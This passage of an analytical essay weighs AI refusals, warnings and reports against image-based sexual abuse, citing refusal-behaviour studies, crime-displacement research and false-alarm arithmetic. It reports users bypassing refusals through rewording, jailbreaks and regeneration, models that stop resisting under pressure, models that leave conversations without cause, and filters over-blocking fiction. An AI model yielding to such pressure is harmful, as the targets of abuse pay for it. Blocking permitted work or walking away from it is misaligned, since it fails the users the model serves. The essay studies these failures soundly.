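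That concern seems weaker in one of their examples. When asked for chatrooms that distribute CSAM, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and gave the number of the Stop It Now helpline for people "struggling with attraction to children". Clicks on Ahmia's warnings suggest that some people who search for CSAM do look at such offers. The suggestion does little harm to a user who finds it offensive, and it gives anyone who wants to stop a number to call.

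The study examined only the models' words. It doesn't show whether users felt ashamed, gave up or tried again.

### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs provide some of the missing information. Comparing people whom a model refused with people whom it helped isn't enough to show how the reply affected them, because the two groups asked for different things. People who make risky requests are more likely to leave after one reply, whether the model refuses or helps.

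Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in models' replies to estimate how a refusal affects whether users write again. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies with an identical one. For example, two people sent the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who left, and helped the other, who continued the conversation. Kireyev estimated the effect of refusal by comparing how often people wrote again after each kind of reply, across many near-identical requests.

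Kireyev applied this method to public logs from two research platforms, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and limited the analysis to requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of people who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly changed some estimates. For Koala-13b, an older model, it reduced the raw gap from 21 points to 3.

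The 13 groups included 22,242 conversations in which the model refused the first request, and the user wrote again in 3,046 of these, or 14%. Some of the other 86% would probably have stopped anyway, since many conversations end after one reply. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024, Kireyev's figures imply that about 21% of people wrote again after a refusal and that 31% would have done so without one.

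Most users who wrote again after a refusal kept pressing. Excluding blank messages, 58% of their replies repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% escalated, for example through threats, manipulation or jailbreak attempts. Only 6.5% of messages escalated after replies that weren't refusals. Users visibly pressed on in roughly one in ten refused conversations (0.14 × 0.78 = 0.11).

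That figure probably understates how often people try again, because Kireyev tracked conversations rather than people. Someone who abandoned a chat after a refusal and made the same request in a new one would count as having left. In one group, 4,483 users had 36,410 conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, or about eight each.

In one group of GPT-3.5 users, many asked for another reply without changing their request, and the model frequently produced what it had just refused. Newer products may be more consistent, but this example shows why the wording of a refusal can't make up for a model that refuses unreliably.

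In the logs, short refusals from the late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced further messages by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones by 9.6. A longer refusal may keep people talking by giving them something to respond to. It isn't clear whether that is good, since they might be accepting an alternative or arguing for the original request. The model also determined the length of each refusal, so short and long refusals may have followed different kinds of requests.

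Smaller studies found similarly mixed reactions. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, one participant came to accept a refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe", and another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

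These studies show that some people leave and others insist, but not whether people are more likely to give up after reading a reason than after a flat "no". Kireyev notes that companies can't easily run experiments on refusing, because half the users would have to get the risky content. Testing different wordings avoids this problem, since the model would refuse everyone. A company could compare a flat refusal, a reason and an offer of help in the kind of randomized trial used to test warnings, and count how often users try again in the same chat or a new one.

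### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI made its main change with GPT-5 in August 2025, when it began training models to give what it calls safe completions. Earlier models mostly complied or refused depending on whether a request looked harmful. The newer models are trained to be as helpful as they can while leaving out dangerous details. This suits requests where the user's intention is unclear, such as a question about how phishing emails fool people. A researcher and a fraudster can get the same safe answer without the model accusing either of them.

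In 2024, OpenAI wrote in the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that refusals should be brief and never preachy. In October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization and honesty. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. The new version therefore leaves the wording of refusals more to the model's judgment.

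Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also warns against lecturing or moralizing when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. It says Claude should be open about declining, though it doesn't always have to explain why, and shouldn't give a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best. The vague replies that people liked in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would break that rule.

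Li and colleagues found ethical reasons in 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals. They counted any reference to harm or illegality as an ethical reason, so "this could hurt the person in the photo" would qualify, even though it doesn't judge the user. The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model moralized, which Anthropic warns against.

Some Claude models can also end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this feature in August 2025 for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children. Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. It shouldn't use it when people may be about to harm themselves or others. Anthropic added the feature mainly to protect the model, in case AI systems have welfare, rather than to change users' behavior.

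*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Fish and Sleight, 2025) found that many models will leave conversations if they have the option, sometimes without having refused anything. This adds friction by interrupting users who keep rewording a request, but they can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message. Anthropic's announcement that Claude can end conversations didn't include figures on what users did next.

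### Arguing a user out of an excuse

The best-known evidence that a model can change people's minds is about conspiracy theories. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterarguments over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. In later experiments by the same researchers, the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts.

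If facts persuade people, some excuses should be much easier to argue with than others. "Nobody is hurt if I keep the picture to myself" rests partly on a belief about how people feel, and a model could reply that most people in one American survey objected to such pictures even when nobody had shared them. "No real child was involved" rests on a belief about how developers trained the tool. "She deserved it" is a judgment that perhaps no fact would change.

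Reasons can matter in moral questions too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save others. Some heard what they believed was an AI give answers that went against the usual view, with or without a sentence or two of justification. Others heard the same answers from six people secretly working for the researchers. On a scale where a lower score means closer agreement, people who heard only the AI's answers averaged 1.56. Those who also heard its reasons averaged 1.23, not far from the 1.12 average of those who heard the six people.

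However, participants answered aloud, so some may have said they agreed with the AI without changing their minds. They had also come to consider moral dilemmas and had no stake in the result. The student wants the picture, so psychologists would expect him to look harder for a flaw in the argument than someone discussing a stranger's choice.

Time is a bigger obstacle. The people who discussed conspiracy theories had agreed to take part in a study and stayed for three rounds, but in Kireyev's logs, people wrote again after only 14% of refusals. The model will usually have only one short reply in which to argue with the student, so its argument will differ little from a warning message.

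A model could engage only the users who write again, but with them a conversation has an advantage over a warning. The designer of a warning has to guess which excuse the user relies on, while a model can respond to the excuse the user gives. If the student replies "relax, it's just a joke", the model can answer that, and if he then switches to "she started it", it can answer that too. A chatbot could do this for one person at a time, as the trainer in the UAE office did for a group of employees.

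A chatbot that argues with a determined user may eventually give in. Most people who write again after a refusal are already pressing for the refused content, and Miller and colleagues found that models that resist at first sometimes stop resisting. The student should therefore not be able to get the picture by persuading the chatbot. A separate filter could block the image whatever the chatbot writes, so that the conversation affects only what he thinks.

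### Does this amount to preaching?

Many users would object to getting a moral lesson when they asked for a picture or an essay. Their objection is fair, because a model often can't tell who is misusing it. A woman who wants to edit a holiday photo to put herself in swimwear would reasonably resent a paragraph on consent. A lecture may also provoke defiance, as a threatening warning may.

The objection is much stronger against moral criticism that judges the student ("You should be ashamed") than against a reason that states a fact about the classmate ("she hasn't agreed to this"). Keeping the reason to one sentence also makes it less annoying to people who had no bad intentions. If the request is ambiguous, asking a question is fairer than giving a reason, because the woman with the holiday photo can answer it.

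Leaving morality out entirely also takes a side. A model sides with the user when it helps the employee write a justification, or when it tells the student his anger is understandable and never mentions the classmate. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people leave such conversations more convinced they are right, and that they enjoy this, so they don't complain.

A more serious worry is the power this gives companies. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made people more lenient or stricter depending on its instructions, apparently without their noticing. A company that secretly set its model to improve users' morals could use the same method to make them more accepting of something that benefits the company. Open disagreement is easier to defend because the student can see that the model has refused, read the reason and reject it. The model also needs to comment only on the picture he asked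 for.

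## Displacement and false alarms

A refusal or a warning may persuade the student to close the image generator, but the classmate is safer only if the student doesn't then open another tool. Criminologists call it displacement when someone who meets an obstacle carries on in another place or by another method. A company that counts only what happens on its own product can't see displacement. It can also overlook the harmless users its measures stop by mistake.

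### The case that misusers will just move

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that rely on freely available face-swapping models. Common safeguards, such as blocking certain words in a prompt, don't apply to these programs because the user only uploads a photo. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) identifies 181 websites that could make sexual images from photos of real people. The sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and some charged as little as $1 per image. People can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without safeguards on their own computer.

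On this view, a student who sees a warning on a mainstream product will simply make the picture elsewhere. That is probably true of a determined offender. Criminologists have studied for decades whether it is true of most people who meet an obstacle.

### Displacement in ordinary crime

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement, and 26% of those checks found signs of it. Slightly more (27%) found signs of the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also falls where the measure doesn't apply.

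The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, distinguishes five forms of displacement. The figures below come from the center's *The Evidence on Displacement*, and the examples are illustrative.

| Form | What the student might do | Checks | Found signs of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Use another tool | 272 | 23% |
| Offence | Spread a sexual rumour instead | 140 | 26% |
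| Target | Pick another classmate | 80 | 33% |
| Tactical | Reword the request | 49 | 22% |
| Temporal | Try again tomorrow | 31 | 36% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of movement, however small, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two amounts, less crime moved nearby, on average, than the measure prevented. Two later reviews also found that displacement is far from inevitable. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covered police operations in particular areas, and *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of larger areas.

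These reviews may still underestimate displacement. Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations, about half of which didn't measure it. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the others had designs too weak to establish confidently whether displacement had occurred. *When Crime Moves* suggests a "dark figure" of undetected displacement, partly because successful policing projects are more likely to be published. Offenders may also switch to crimes that police rarely detect, such as internet fraud.

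Displacement is often limited because moving takes effort. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Offenders who do move tend to choose nearby places and familiar methods. Career criminals, people with addictions and people who want money are the most likely to move. A scammer will therefore probably try another chatbot if one refuses, while a student who was only curious may not bother.

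Displacement is probably more common in AI misuse than in street crime, because the student can find another tool online in a minute and needs no new skills to use it. But he still has to decide to search for a service that undresses people, trust an unknown website with the photo and perhaps pay. Those steps are harder to call a passing joke than a request typed into a chatbot he already had open.

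### What happened when online services closed

The best measurements of displacement come from services that rent out DDoS attacks. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half soon returned at new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40%, and the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks.

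Visits to the services that police had closed were a poor measure of success. Judging by those visits alone, the operation looked very successful, but the number of attacks soon recovered, presumably because customers found other suppliers. Similarly, when an AI company reports a fall in forbidden requests on its own product, users may have taken those requests elsewhere.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a shutdown closer to the student's case. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. A week later, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes shut down. The researchers counted posts on three other sites that host such images. For each site, they combined its other pornographic sections into a comparison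 that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section, then measured how far the two diverged over the next 23 weeks.

The deepfake section of one site had about 737 more posts a week than expected from the comparison, and 111 more newly active contributors. A second site's section for AI-generated images had about 103 more posts a week than expected. The third site was an anonymous forum where people ask others to make or find sexual images, and its request section had about 3,294 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

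Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites, although they also report that it grew overall. Judging by their figures, growth appears to have been the larger part. The closed site had averaged about 130 posts a week, or about 49,000 over roughly seven years. The increase on the first site alone was more than five times that weekly average, so the closed site's users are unlikely to account for it unless they had become much busier towards the end. The increase began in March, before either event. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, so a section for AI images would probably have outgrown other pornography anyway. The study is good evidence that a new law and a major closure didn't reduce this activity on the sites that stayed open, but weaker evidence that the same people moved there.

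Lawsuits against nudify services had a similarly unclear effect. In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney announced that 10 websites had shut down (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*), and later put the number at 11, "at least in California" (Indicator, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Yet ten leading services received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, and one of them had more than doubled its usual traffic (Indicator, *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*). This is consistent with users moving from closed services to open ones, but nobody followed individual users, and the total might have grown faster without the lawsuits.

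Prosecutors continue to close sites. In September 2026, New York seized 12 websites that held sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Researchers could measure whether other sites gained visitors after the seizure.

### What happened after Grok's limits

X kept Grok available but limited what it would do. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and April 1, 2026. Most came between late December and January 11, just before X blocked such edits. Users still posted about 33,000 of these requests in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped producing the images.

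The fall may reflect the block, the end of a trend or both. It doesn't show whether people went elsewhere, and traffic figures for nudify services probably couldn't either. The ten most popular services in ISD's sample had 161 million visits from December to February. If each of the 428,000 requests had become a visit to one of them, the total would have risen by less than 0.3%.

There are reasons to expect less displacement from Grok than from a closed deepfake forum. Many Grok users were replying to a picture they had just come across, whereas a forum's regular visitors had already gone looking for this material. A private website also wouldn't give those Grok users the same audience.

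Traffic figures for a single country can be even more misleading. After Ofcom began investigating one nudify service, its provider blocked visitors with British internet addresses. When Britain made age checks compulsory for pornography in July 2025, visits to popular sites fell at once. But The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that use of software to bypass the restrictions surged. Such software can make a British visitor appear to be in another country, so some of the missing visits may have been counted there instead.

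Partial displacement reduces the benefit of a measure but may not eliminate it. Suppose a warning stops 28 of 100 people from making a picture, and seven of those 28 use a nudify service instead. There would be 21 fewer pictures. However, if each output from the service did four times as much harm as a picture from the original product, the gain would disappear (7 × 4 = 28). This could happen if the original product only put people in bikinis and the service made pornographic videos. These numbers are invented because no study has measured how many people go elsewhere after a warning on an AI product.

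### How many innocent people see a warning

Software that decides who gets a warning makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when misuse is rare. In the following invented example, a million people each send one request to an AI product, and 1,000 of the requests are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

misusers warned = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

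innocent people warned = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of warned people who are misusers = 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8%

The detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that it warns 11 innocent people for every misuser.

The text warning in the GetFit honeypot reduced attempts by about 28%. If it worked equally well here, and all 900 misusers would otherwise have gone ahead, about 252 would stop. The other 648 would continue, and the 100 whom the detector missed would see no warning, so harmful requests would fall by about 25%. Given the honeypot's margin of error alone, the number who stop could be anywhere from roughly 75 to 435. If a quarter of the 252 then used another tool, the warning would prevent only 189 harmful requests across all tools.

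The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. The table uses the same detector and the same 28% reduction, and leaves out displacement.

| Harmful requests per million | People warned | Share who are misusers | Harmful requests stopped | Innocent people warned per request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,089 | 1% | 25 | About 400 |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 8% | 252 | About 40 |
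| 10,000 | 18,900 | 48% | 2,520 | About 4 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 91% | 25,200 | Fewer than 1 |

The number of innocent people warned hardly changes from row to row, while the number of misusers warned rises in proportion to the base rate. A company can't set the base rate, but it can choose to use the detector where misuse is more common. Misuse probably makes up a far larger share of requests to alter clothing in photos of people than of requests for recipes, so warnings on the clothing requests would bother fewer innocent people for each harmful picture prevented.

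Reducing false alarms would also help more than catching the last few misusers. In the original example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of misusers among warned people from 8% to 47%. Catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 90% would raise that share only to 9%.

Innocent people may also give up after a warning. If 28% of the 9,990 did so, the company would lose about 2,800 harmless requests to stop 252 harmful ones. The true number is probably lower, because people who know they have done nothing wrong have less reason to stop. No study of an AI product has measured how many do.

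### False alarms in real products

Searching for the common name of the crime triggers Google's box about CSAM, so people who only want a news story also see it. Umbach and colleagues don't estimate how many of the searches that trigger the box are harmless.

News can change the base rate quickly. In March 2025, Austrian police arrested self-styled "pedo-hunters" who had attacked gay men, and the story probably led many people to search for the subject. Google showed no box in Austria, but in a country with one, many more innocent people would have seen it during the same surge, even with no change in the software.

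Users of AI products report similar mistakes. According to the University of Chicago's account of Reddit posts collected by Gao and colleagues, people generally said filters blocked obviously malicious content effectively. But fiction writers complained that tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists had trouble with ambiguous words. One person was so afraid of "triggering arbitrary warnings" that they ended up not using the tool. These posts can't show how often such mistakes happen.

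### What each mistake costs

| Mistake | What an innocent user may lose | How they can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A few seconds, and perhaps some peace of mind | Continue |
| Refusal | The picture, story or answer they needed | Reword the request, appeal or use another tool |
| Report to the police | Privacy, reputation and possibly the account | Persuade the company or investigators, if they learn of the report |

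A mistaken warning usually does little harm. If it takes ten seconds to read, the 40 innocent people warned for each harmful request prevented lose less than seven minutes in total. That seems worth it to prevent a sexual picture of a classmate, though perhaps not to prevent one dishonest paragraph in an essay. The calculation leaves out distress, which could be considerable if the warning implies that an innocent person is looking for child abuse. Since 92% of the people warned in the example are innocent, the company should write the message with them in mind.

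A mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken warning, because the user doesn't get what they came for. Gao and colleagues found that appeals, where they existed, could be very slow, and they recommend using warnings instead of blocks where possible. That makes sense for violence in a novel, but less so for sexual pictures of real people, because a reliable block would stop all 900 detected misusers and a warning only 252. For each harmful request prevented, the block would turn away about 11 innocent people, while the warning would be shown to 40.

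Refusals can also displace innocent users. A novelist whose requests are repeatedly blocked may switch to an open-weight model, which people can run with fewer restrictions (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*). The novelist's writing there is harmless, but any safeguards on the first product no longer apply if they later make a harmful request.

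A mistaken report to the police is more serious than a mistaken refusal. For example, a parent who uploads a photo of a toddler's rash to ask what it is could be suspected of a serious crime, and can't fix that by rewording the question. The American clearing house to which companies must report apparent CSAM received more than 20 million reports in 2024. Umbach and colleagues note that the reporting requirement leads to duplicate and false reports, with well-documented harms.

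Too many reports can also hide the urgent ones. Kelley and colleagues describe a day in 2023 when a single viral meme led to a million reports, which the clearing house could handle only because software grouped them. The experts they cite fear that generative AI could produce a similar number of unique images, which would be much harder to group.

In the invented example, if the company reported everyone the detector flagged, it would accuse 9,990 innocent people. Suppose people first reviewed each case, clearing 99% of the innocent people and mistakenly clearing 10% of the misusers. The company would then report 810 misusers and about 100 innocent people, so about one report in nine would still be wrong. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to trigger a warning but far too inaccurate to justify a report, even after careful human review.
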